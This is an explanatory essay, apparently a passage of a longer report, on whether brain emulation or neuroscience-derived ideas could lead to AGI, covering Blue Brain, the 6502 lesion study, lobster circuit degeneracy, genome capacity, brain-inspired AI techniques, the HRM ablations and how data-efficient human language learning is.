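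Blue Brain produced a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. That is one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain. The team had no connectome to work from, so they filled the space with computer-generated neurons, placed synapses where the branches came close together, and removed the surplus until the totals matched experiments. The model's activity resembles recordings from living animals in several ways, but many different settings could produce similar activity, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model works the way a rat's cortex does. The project also left behind useful tools for combining data from different laboratories.

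### Emulation as a route to AGI

Emulation is attractive because it has a simpler argument for why it would succeed than any other approach. The human brain already works, so a faithful enough copy of one should be generally intelligent when run, even if no one understands why.

But judging whether a copy is "faithful enough" takes a good deal of theory. Builders can't copy every molecule, so they have to leave things out, and they can't tell what is safe to leave out without knowing something about what each part does. If the finished model doesn't think, they will also need some understanding of those parts to find out why. An afternoon's experiment can reveal a mistake in a model of a fly's feeding circuit, but a mistake in how synapses change over months might become apparent only when the simulated mind never learns to talk.

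Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, with data pooled from many individuals. Pooling may work for flies, whose wiring varies little between individuals. But much of what a person knows depends on connections that differ between people, so an emulation averaged from many brains would probably know very little. It would have to learn as a child does, so its builders would need to get the brain's learning rules right. The alternative is to copy one adult's brain precisely enough to preserve what that person had learned, which is harder than anything in Schons's estimates.

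Artificial neural networks are also far ahead of emulation. They already do much of the work that people wanted AGI for, and companies can sell each version to help pay for the next. Half a human connectome would be valuable to neuroscientists but couldn't do that work. Even a finished emulation would be expensive to run. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour. The emulated mind might be no cleverer than the person it came from and would probably think more slowly.

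Better AI will help with emulation, as it already has with proofreading. Schons doubts that it will change the dates much, because preparing tissue and recording from living animals take time however good the software is. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to make AI safer, on the theory that machines with human-like brains might share human values, but is now less sure of that because AI is developing so fast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. More money and staff could therefore speed it up considerably, but they would have to speed it up by decades for emulation to produce the first AGI.

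## Whether neuroscience can find out how the brain computes

Researchers could try to work out the brain's algorithms from data instead of copying a whole brain. They already have plenty of data. *Inventing the Future* (2025), the roadmap of the NIH BRAIN Initiative, a large American research programme, puts the programme's archives at nearly 12 petabytes. Yet it describes researchers as only beginning to understand the brain's building blocks after ten years of work, and notes that few frameworks turn biological mechanisms into computational principles. Researchers may need more data, or their methods may be unable to turn data into understanding, however much they collect.

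### Neuroscience on a computer chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested neuroscience's methods on a machine that people already understand. The MOS 6502, a 1975 processor, ran early Apple computers and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They recorded ten seconds of the simulated chip starting up each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

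Any student of computer engineering can explain what the chip does. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder switches on an arithmetic unit containing adders, which consist of logic gates made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience's methods would lead to this explanation.

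They began with lesions, the counterpart of studying patients with brain damage. They jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while jamming any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors that stopped only one game do simple jobs, such as helping to add, that only that game used as it started up. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

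Jonas and Kording next looked at tuning, meaning what makes a unit respond. They treated each time a transistor switched from off to on as a neuron's pulse, and compared the rate of pulses with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular levels of brightness. None of the five they picked out was directly involved in setting the brightness. The pattern probably arose because different stages of a game use different colours and different parts of the chip.

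The other methods also found patterns without explaining the chip:

| Method | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", including one that stores data | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Averaging activity over small areas | Rhythms like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one area's past activity helps predict another's | Some true links, such as from the registers (small stores for numbers) to the accumulator (which holds results) | In Pitfall, the link back from the accumulator to the registers |
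| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes an instruction |

Jonas and Kording already had a complete record of every transistor, so more data wouldn't have helped. They thought better experiments would have helped. Starting a game uses many functions at once, and a chip that only did addition would have given much clearer results. Better theory would also have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

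### How far the chip resembles a brain

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists loved it and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a chip runs any program on the same hardware, whereas learning changes the brain's.

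This difference matters most for the lesions. All three games use the same adders, so breaking an adder could reveal little about any one game. Brain areas are more specialised. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) notes that people who lose one area of cortex have permanent trouble recognising faces. But knowing where the brain recognises faces doesn't explain how it does so. Zador told Science News that neuroscientists can match functions to brain areas but "don't actually understand how the brain computes".

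In other ways the chip should be easier to understand than a brain. It does exactly the same thing every time, and it has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Brains also have backup circuits that can hide the effect of a lesion.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) showed that single lesions can mislead even in a tiny network that plays Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Removing one of its neurons barely changed the score. But cutting only that neuron's connection to itself lowered the score more than any other single cut, even though removing the neuron also removed that connection.

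Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed many combinations of neurons and averaged how much each neuron added to the score. The same neuron was the most important by this measure. The method works, but *N* neurons have 2*ᴺ* possible combinations, about a million for 20 neurons and 10³⁰ for 100, so they tested a sample. Testing a sample is much harder in a living brain.

Brains may be easier to understand than this suggests. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that a few biological constraints push individual neurons to stand for meaningful things. Two of these constraints are that neurons can't fire at negative rates and that firing uses energy.

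Suppose two neurons represent two unrelated quantities, *x* and *y*, which each vary evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron handles one quantity, they can fire at rates of *x* + 1 and *y* + 1. If energy use grows with the square of the firing rate, they use 8/3 units on average. Each neuron could instead respond to a mixture of the two quantities, at rates of (*x* + *y*)/√2 + √2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2 + √2. The neurons would then carry the same information but use 14/3 units, 75% more. A brain that minimizes energy use would therefore keep the quantities separate, and an experimenter could read each one from a single neuron.

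The approach has worked best where researchers already knew what the circuit computes. A fly tracks which way it is facing by adding up its turns, and artificial networks trained on a similar task develop the same mechanism that neuroscientists found in the fly. But Whittington and Dorrell call their own thesis "a long way from substantiated". They say that in vision, researchers don't know the algorithm and often don't know what task it performs.

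### Many circuits, one rhythm

A further difficulty is that very different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a small group of neurons that drives a rhythm in a lobster's stomach. Three kinds of neuron fire in a fixed order, over and over. The researchers built a model with one neuron of each kind and seven synapses, and tried every combination of a few settings. They used five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third, five strengths for four of the synapses and six for the other three:

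5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits.

About 4 million of these, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared the circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as how long each burst lasted. They found that 452,516 circuits, 2.2% of the total, fell within the normal range on all 15.

These circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum tested. The seventh had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. Even when Prinz and colleagues picked one circuit and looked for others within 10% of it on every feature, they found hundreds, so someone who knew the rhythm perfectly would still not know which circuit was producing it.

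In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. A circuit that works in a simulation may never grow in a lobster. Real circuits also have to keep working when hormones and other chemicals alter their neurons, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that this requirement would rule out some of their models. But *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* later modeled the same rhythm and also found wide variation. Among circuits with similar timing, seven of 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

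Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by disturbing a circuit as well as watching it, because two circuits that look identical when left alone may react differently when disturbed. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, injecting current into one neuron shifts the timing of the circuit's rhythm, and the size of the shift can show how strongly particular neurons are connected.

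Many circuits can do the same job, which is good news for someone who wants to build AGI, because they need only one that works, even if it isn't the one in the lobster.

### Learning how to learn

Byrnes is optimistic because he thinks a complicated circuit can have a simple function. The lobster's circuit is horribly complicated, he argues, but it produces a rhythm, which a programmer can write in a single line of code. He expects that any circuit that contributes to intelligence, however messy its workings, also does something useful that people can understand and program in their own way.

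He also divides what is in an adult's head into three parts: learning algorithms, the knowledge they have acquired, and instincts present from birth. A machine can acquire its own knowledge and do without most human instincts, which leaves the learning algorithms. Some neuroscientists would partly agree with him. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes a proposal to study the architecture, goals and learning rules of trained networks instead of looking for simple accounts of what they do.

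Byrnes therefore reaches the odd conclusion that human intelligence may be easier to understand than a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. Any quirk of the worm's nervous system could be an accident or a response to a danger that arises once in five generations, and nobody can tell which. With human intelligence, researchers know what they are trying to explain, such as how people hold conversations and invent things.

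The argument reduces how much of the brain we need to understand, but what remains could still be a lot. The part Byrnes needs is the hardest to observe. He says that experiments on adults mostly reveal what they have learned, and experiments on babies mostly reveal instincts. He guessed that AGI of this kind might take a few decades. He acknowledges that many neuroscientists think understanding the brain will take centuries, but says they mean understanding all of it.

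### What fits in a genome

Cannell makes a stronger claim about how much of the mind is learned, calling the brain a universal learning machine. On this view, people are born with general learning machinery, a rough layout, a reward system and a few simple circuits, and they learn almost everything else from experience. The rival view, popular in evolutionary psychology, is that the brain evolved many specialised modules.

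The size of the genome looks like strong evidence for Cannell. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador compares the genome's capacity with what it would take to list every connection in the brain. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, the full list needs

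10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 460 terabytes. That is some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if it did nothing but describe the brain. (Zador rounds this up to a factor of a million, which the higher synapse counts that others give would exceed.) The worm *C. elegans* has no such problem. Its 7,000 or so synapses would take only about 7 kilobytes to list.

So the genome can't specify the human brain synapse by synapse, but experience needn't supply the rest, because a short rule can produce a lot of structure. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a brain of any size. Chance can also fill in details that don't matter. The genome's 750 megabytes leaves plenty of room for instincts, since even 1% of it is a thousand times the size of the worm's entire list of connections.

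Zador uses the same arithmetic to argue for nearly the opposite of Cannell's conclusion. He thinks most animal behaviour is innate and that evolution has compressed it into rules for wiring a brain. A colt walks within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves them too little time to learn these skills from scratch. Some species of deer mice dig long, complex burrows and others dig simple ones. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

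Zador suggests that passing this knowledge through a small genome may even be useful, because it favours general rules over details that happened to suit one ancestor. Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, treat the problem as lossy compression, like storing a photograph in a smaller file that keeps only what matters.

These examples count strongly against the idea that brains in general start almost blank, but less strongly against Cannell's claim about people. Human babies can do very little, and no gene can contain instructions for chess or calculus. Zador agrees that humans spend an unusually long time learning. He also thinks inborn structure helps them learn quickly, for example when babies who can already tell faces apart learn particular ones.

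### How uniform the cortex is

If every part of the cortex ran the same learning algorithm, researchers would have only one to find. Cannell's best evidence for a single algorithm is an experiment published in 2000, in which surgeons rerouted the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Their auditory cortex developed cells that respond to edges, like those in visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues also use visual cortex to process the echoes.

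In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) dispute the usual view that brain tissue takes on a new role in such cases. ScienceAlert cites the ferrets as a striking example of this apparent rewiring. According to a University of Cambridge summary, the auditory cortex of cats born deaf seems to switch to vision, yet it starts processing sound as soon as the cats receive a cochlear implant. Makin and Krakauer also found no compelling evidence that the visual cortex of people born blind gains an ability it didn't already have.

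Their criticism weakens the claim that any piece of cortex can learn to do anything, but it doesn't rule out a uniform cortex. If auditory cortex could handle images all along, that may be because it performs much the same operation as visual cortex on whatever signals reach it.

The anatomy also suggests that the cortex repeats one basic circuit, as biologists have long suspected. Zador describes the wiring of visual and auditory cortex as quite similar, with some peculiarities in each. The same areas specialise in the same tasks in nearly everyone, which looks like evidence for built-in modules, but Cannell replies that location could explain much of this, because the area nearest the input from the eyes will naturally learn to see. Even if the circuit is the same everywhere, nobody yet knows what algorithm it runs.

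The cortex also doesn't work alone. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, a commentary from the software company Galois, attributes intelligence to the whole brain, which has several learning and memory systems running side by side. Cannell accepts a version of this and gives a central role to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that he thinks control which parts of the cortex pass information to which others.

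### What rewards add

A learning algorithm also needs something to aim for. Cannell uses taste as an example. Babies are born liking some tastes and disliking others, and experience refines these preferences until some adults enjoy coffee and beer. Byrnes thinks older parts of the brain steer the cortex in similar ways, for instance by marking human speech as worth attention. He expects these inborn signals to be harder to understand than the cortex, because evolution could preserve a messy instinct, even one that helped in 500 situations and did harm in 499.

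If people need hundreds of such signals to become intelligent, then finding the learning algorithm would be only part of the job. But engineers can supply other goals, and the ones they use to train language models did not come from a map of human instincts. So the brain's reward system probably matters more for a machine's goals than for its abilities. Byrnes doesn't think AGI requires an understanding of human social instincts, but he thinks such an understanding would greatly help anyone who wants AGI to care about people.

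### Whether the mystery matters

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that the brain's complexity, which people often take as a sign that AGI must be far off, is almost no evidence of that. Even if a simple artificial network ten times the size of a brain were enough for AGI, human brains would look just as complicated as they do now. Evolution would still have favoured a small brain full of clever tricks, because a larger one needs more food and is harder to fit through the birth canal. It would also have built in instincts, because an animal that takes ten times as long to learn is likely to be eaten before it has learned enough. And it would have needed some way to make the animal want to reproduce. Kokotajlo suggests that much of the brain's complexity may serve this last purpose and add little to its intelligence.

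The brain's complexity must still be some evidence that AGI is hard to build, because a simple brain would have been evidence that it is easier. But the evidence may be very weak. Suppose the chance of finding a complicated brain was 95% if AGI is easy and 99% if it is hard. Finding one then multiplies the odds that AGI is hard by 0.99/0.95, an increase of about 4%.

Kokotajlo compares AGI with flight. In the nineteenth century nobody understood how buzzards could soar for miles without flapping, and engineers still lack a complete theory of flapping flight. Building aircraft didn't require either explanation. Aircraft arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. Kokotajlo is right to call this one example weak evidence about AGI, because nobody has checked whether other inventions with natural counterparts followed the same course.

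Kokotajlo says that to show AGI is far off, a sceptic must do more than name something that brains have and machines lack. The sceptic must also show that AGI needs it and that engineers won't find it soon. In 2019, for example, Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning, and that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities. Language models have since become fluent and proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. Engineers did not base the models' structure on the wiring of the cortex, and they still can't explain most of what the models learn.

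A better candidate is the ability to learn from little data. Kokotajlo suggested a sceptic might argue that jobs such as running a company offer too few examples for a slow learner, that decades of research haven't closed the gap between machines and people, and that larger networks alone won't close it. He thought the form of this argument was good but wasn't convinced its claims were true.

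## What ideas taken from the brain have done for AI

Engineers have borrowed ideas from the brain since 1943, long before anyone could explain how it computes. That year the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. If two inputs can each be 0 or 1, a threshold of 2 makes the unit fire only when both are on (a logical "and"), and a threshold of 1 makes it fire when at least one is on (a logical "or"). Networks of these units can carry out any logical operation.

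The model has not held up as a description of the brain. *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb, who calls the model "complete rubbish" because nervous systems aren't wired like that. But it was useful for building AI despite its inaccuracy. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt gave similar units adjustable weights so that they could learn from examples, and today's large AI systems are made of units descended from his.

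### From cats to image recognition

Convolution, the method behind most machine vision of the 2010s, came from neuroscience more directly than anything else in AI. From the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while others responded to an edge at that angle anywhere in a wider area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each cell of the second type pools signals from several of the first. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this plan, alternating layers that detect a pattern at every position with layers that ignore small shifts. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten postcodes.

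The design greatly reduces the number of weights the network has to learn. LeCun's first layer had 768 units and received an image of 256 pixels. Connecting every unit to every pixel would have taken 196,608 weights. Instead, each unit received input from a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, and the units formed 12 groups that each shared one set of weights. This left 12 × 25 = 300 weights to learn, plus one threshold per unit. The small patches resemble what Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. The exact sharing comes from engineering, since nobody knows of a way for a brain to keep thousands of separate synapses equal.

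Later work suggests that convolution, the design borrowed from the brain, builds in a good assumption about images that helps most when training examples are scarce. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained networks with very little built-in knowledge of images. These networks did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million pictures, but as well or better when trained on 300 million.

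### When the algorithm came first

Temporal-difference learning predates the dopamine research that people often credit as its source. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it from psychologists' theories of how animals learn to expect rewards, and Sutton published the general method in 1988. A program that learned draughts in the 1950s had already used a similar technique.

The method learns to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the next one. If *V*(*s*) is the reward a learner expects from situation *s*, and it then receives reward *r* and arrives in situation *s*′, its error is

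δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then raises or lowers *V*(*s*) by a small fraction of δ. Suppose that a light always comes on shortly before a monkey gets juice worth 1, and that γ is 1. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the light itself predicts the juice. The error is now 1 when the light unexpectedly comes on and 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1.

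In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. Before training, the cells fired in a burst when the juice came. After training, they fired at the light instead, and went quiet when expected juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how this pattern matched Sutton's algorithm. AI therefore got the idea from studies of animal behaviour, and neuroscience confirmed it later.

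AI researchers had found that programs play video games better if they learn the whole range of rewards that might follow a move, rather than just the average. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind found in recordings from mice that the responses of some dopamine cells consistently reflect higher estimates of reward than those of others, as this method would predict.

In experience replay, a learner stores past experiences and keeps retraining on a random sample of them. DeepMind used the method in a program that learned dozens of Atari games, and called it biologically inspired in its 2015 paper because a rat's hippocampus seems to replay the day's events during sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had given robots experience replay by 1992, because experiences are hard to collect and wasteful to use only once. The best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats came out in 1994. Neuroscience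 may have encouraged DeepMind to take seriously a method that engineers already had.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, and three colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that finding a known algorithm in the brain is a good reason to keep working on it, since it is then probably part of a generally intelligent system. Such encouragement can be valuable, and it requires much less of neuroscience than supplying the designs.

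### Backpropagation, transformers and scale

Backpropagation, one of the things that matter most to current AI, is an application of calculus and owes little to the brain. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the underlying method in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized its use in neural networks in 1986. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, soon objected that real neurons don't seem able to send precise error signals backwards through the same connections. Researchers have since found approximations that might suit neurons better, but nobody has shown that the brain uses one.

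In 2017, a Google team working on translation developed the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. For each word in a passage, it scores how relevant every other word is and takes an average weighted by those scores. Engineers call this "attention", but they borrowed little beyond the name from psychology. Much of the transformer's appeal was that it can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips. People, by contrast, hear words one at a time and can't keep an exact copy of the last hundred thousand.

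The case for making networks bigger came from measurement. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the training compute. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. Within a wide range, details such as the number of layers hardly affected the error, which was discouraging for researchers who hoped to copy a better arrangement of layers from the cortex.

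Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) made a broader argument from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and machine vision. In each field, building in researchers' knowledge of the problem helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, later did better. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complicated, and that researchers should stop trying to build them in and instead build methods that can discover them.

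The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that convolution is itself human knowledge about images and was essential to the successes Sutton described. Dosovitskiy's result the following year weakened that example, but only for people who had 300 million images to train on.

Sutton's lesson is a reason not to copy the cortex's particular feature detectors or the steps by which people think they reason. It is less of an objection to borrowing a learning rule, because a learning rule is the kind of general method Sutton recommends. Sutton's own best-known algorithm grew out of research on animals. In 2025 Sutton told Patel that someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

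### A brain-inspired model taken apart

These histories can't show how AI would have developed without ideas from the brain. An experiment on a small model from 2025 comes closer to a controlled test, because outside researchers removed the model's brain-inspired part and measured the difference.

Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, described HRM in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). Because brains process information at several speeds, they gave HRM a slow module for planning and a fast one for working out details. It has only 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 examples, yet it solved hard Sudokus and mazes that much larger language models could not. They also reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 test in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new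 grid.

The foundation behind the test checked the model on 100 hidden puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives its score as 32%, which the foundation found impressive for such a small network, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which it did not. The testers then changed one component at a time:

| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM, without any tuning |
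| Let the model revise its answer once instead of not at all | Up 13 points |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on examples from the puzzles in the test | Down from 41% to 31% |
| Make 30 altered versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

HRM's fast and slow modules, the main idea it took from the brain, made little difference. Replacing them with a transformer lowered the score only slightly, and HRM's greater use of computing may explain part of that gap. Most of the gain came from a loop that feeds the model's answer back in for it to improve. The loop mattered most in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on a single pass than one trained with only one.

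The tests also showed that the figure of 1,000 examples understates how much data HRM trained on. It trained on the worked examples from the puzzles it would be tested on, though not on their answers, and on up to a thousand rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of each. HRM identifies each puzzle by a code and can't attempt one whose code it hasn't seen in training, whereas a person needs neither the code nor the extra versions.

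The brain is full of loops and could still be credited with inspiring the one in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), but the idea also has other sources. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three different looping networks, including HRM, steadily corrected their answers over 16 steps, while a plain transformer stayed at more than 30 wrong cells. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also notes evidence that looping, not hierarchy, explains most of HRM's success. But ARC Prize points out that an earlier network, the Universal Transformer, already had such a loop. Mathematicians were also using repetition to improve rough answers centuries before anyone recorded a neuron.

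Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's Montreal laboratory then built a simpler version without the biological rationale. The Tiny Recursive Model replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network of 7 million weights, about a quarter of HRM's number. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reported that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It beat several leading language models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their weights, and ARC Prize gave the work first place in its 2025 paper awards. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) noted that the model's performance could be due to its design, extra computing at test time or assumptions that suit these particular puzzles.

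These scores are now out of date. Large general-purpose models have since mastered ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, while the tiny models can solve only the kinds of puzzle they train on.

### The case for borrowing more

In an article republished by the MIT School of Science, DiCarlo argues that measurements of the brain show engineers where to look for the algorithm behind an ability such as vision. A great many algorithms might explain such an ability, he writes, so the right one is hard to find without guidance.

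Evidence from DiCarlo's laboratory partly supports this. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, DiCarlo and others compared many artificial networks with neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. The better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the neurons' responses, even though nobody had fitted the network to those responses. Good solutions did tend to resemble the brain's, but engineers hadn't needed the recordings to find them. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf, DiCarlo and others found that once networks passed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, further gains in accuracy no longer made them much more like the brain.

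George and colleagues offer a way to decide which facts about the brain are worth borrowing. Most are probably quirks of biology, so the researchers look for features that also match something about the world and make a computation easier. For instance, the visual cortex handles outlines and surfaces in partly separate streams, which matches the fact that an object's shape and colouring can vary independently. A program that stores 1,000 shapes and 100 surfaces separately needs 1,100 descriptions, instead of the 100,000 needed to store every combination.

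George and colleagues used several features of the cortex in a vision program called the Recursive Cortical Network. In 2017 they reported that it could break CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites used to tell people from machines, and that it beat a deep network at reading text in photographs with about 300 times less training data. This is probably the best result so far from deliberately borrowing from the cortex, but it was about reading letters, and no leading AI system uses the design. George and colleagues compared each deep network to an animal confined to its niche. They expected generality to need an architecture more like the neocortex, but language models have since become far more general without one.

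In their NeuroAI paper, Zador and colleagues want researchers to concentrate on what all animals can do. They propose an "embodied Turing test" in which an artificial beaver, for example, has to build a dam as well as a real beaver does. Movement and perception evolved over hundreds of millions of years and language in a small fraction of that time, so they expect an AI that masters the older skills to find the newer ones comparatively easy. Machines learned to prove theorems before they could reliably tidy a kitchen, which shows that the older skills need not come first, though it doesn't refute the proposal as a way to build better robots.

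The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has suggested borrowing the brain's goals for AI. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that brains, like artificial networks, learn by reducing error, but that they use many measures of error, which differ between brain areas and change as a child grows. An infant might start with a crude inborn preference for anything resembling a face, then use the faces it finds to train a better detector. AI companies began with one simple goal, predicting text, and got much further with it than this proposal would have suggested. Nobody has a list of the brain's goals, so it is unknown whether they would work better.

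### How much people learn from how little

The strongest reason to think AI developers can still learn from the brain is that people learn language from far fewer words than machines do. A person who hears 15,000 words a day until the age of 20 and, from the age of six, also reads for an hour a day at 250 words a minute takes in about 190 million words. AI developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about one and a third tokens, so the total is roughly 250 million tokens.

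The leading American companies don't publish how much text they use. Alibaba, a Chinese company, said that it trained Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. The gap depends on how generously one counts a person's experience:

| What a person meets by the age of 20 | Tokens | Qwen3 used this many times more |
|---|---|---|
| The talk and reading described above | 250 million | 140,000 |
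| Speech in every waking minute | 1.4 billion | 26,000 |
| A very generous 3 billion | 3 billion | 12,000 |

startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, a description of the start-up, puts a person's total at "a few billion text tokens" at most, which roughly matches the last row.

Part of the gap comes from how much more the machine learns. Qwen3's training text covers 119 languages and dialects, and more law, medicine and programming than any one person could read. Matching a person's grasp of one language takes much less text. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, researchers competed to train models on no more than 100 million words. The winning models went over the same text many times, and they beat models trained on trillions of words on the organisers' tests of grammar and comprehension. Many entrants imitated childhood by training on easy text before harder text, but this mostly didn't help.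 The winners' success came more from an improved transformer.

Another objection is that evolution has already done much of a child's learning. But whatever evolution passes on has to fit in the genome's 750 megabytes. At four characters a token, Qwen3's training text fills about 144 terabytes, or 190,000 times as much. So children can't have inherited a large store of facts, though they may have inherited a good learning rule and some useful assumptions about the world. These must be compact, which is encouraging for anyone trying to find them, but they could still be hard to find, because they came from selection among an enormous number of animals over half a billion years.

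People also learn by looking at things and handling them. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model of the time. Most of those bytes are redundant, since one moment looks much like the next, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason. Even so, seeing things must make many words easier to learn. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one small child. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the matching picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is far less than a toddler can do with language, but the video covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours.

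Training may also correspond to evolution and schooling together rather than to childhood, because a trained model can learn new things quickly. It can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, and GPT-6 Astra worked out most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than the median person. This learning doesn't change the model's weights, however, so it is lost unless the model keeps notes.

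The gap matters most where data can't be bought or generated. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet contains about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, only eight times what Qwen3 used. In mathematics and programming, models can practise on problems that a computer checks, but robotics and laboratory science have no similarly easy source of data.

### Two expensive bets

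In 2026, investors put more than $1.6 billion into two young companies working on these problems. Flapping Airplanes, which the brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded with Aidan Smith in late 2025, aims to make models 1,000 times more data-efficient. Its founders regard the brain as "the floor, not the ceiling" for AI, according to TechCrunch's *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is 'the floor, not the ceiling'* (2026). They use the brain mainly as an existence proof. If a person can learn to reason from a few billion tokens, some machine can too, perhaps from fewer.

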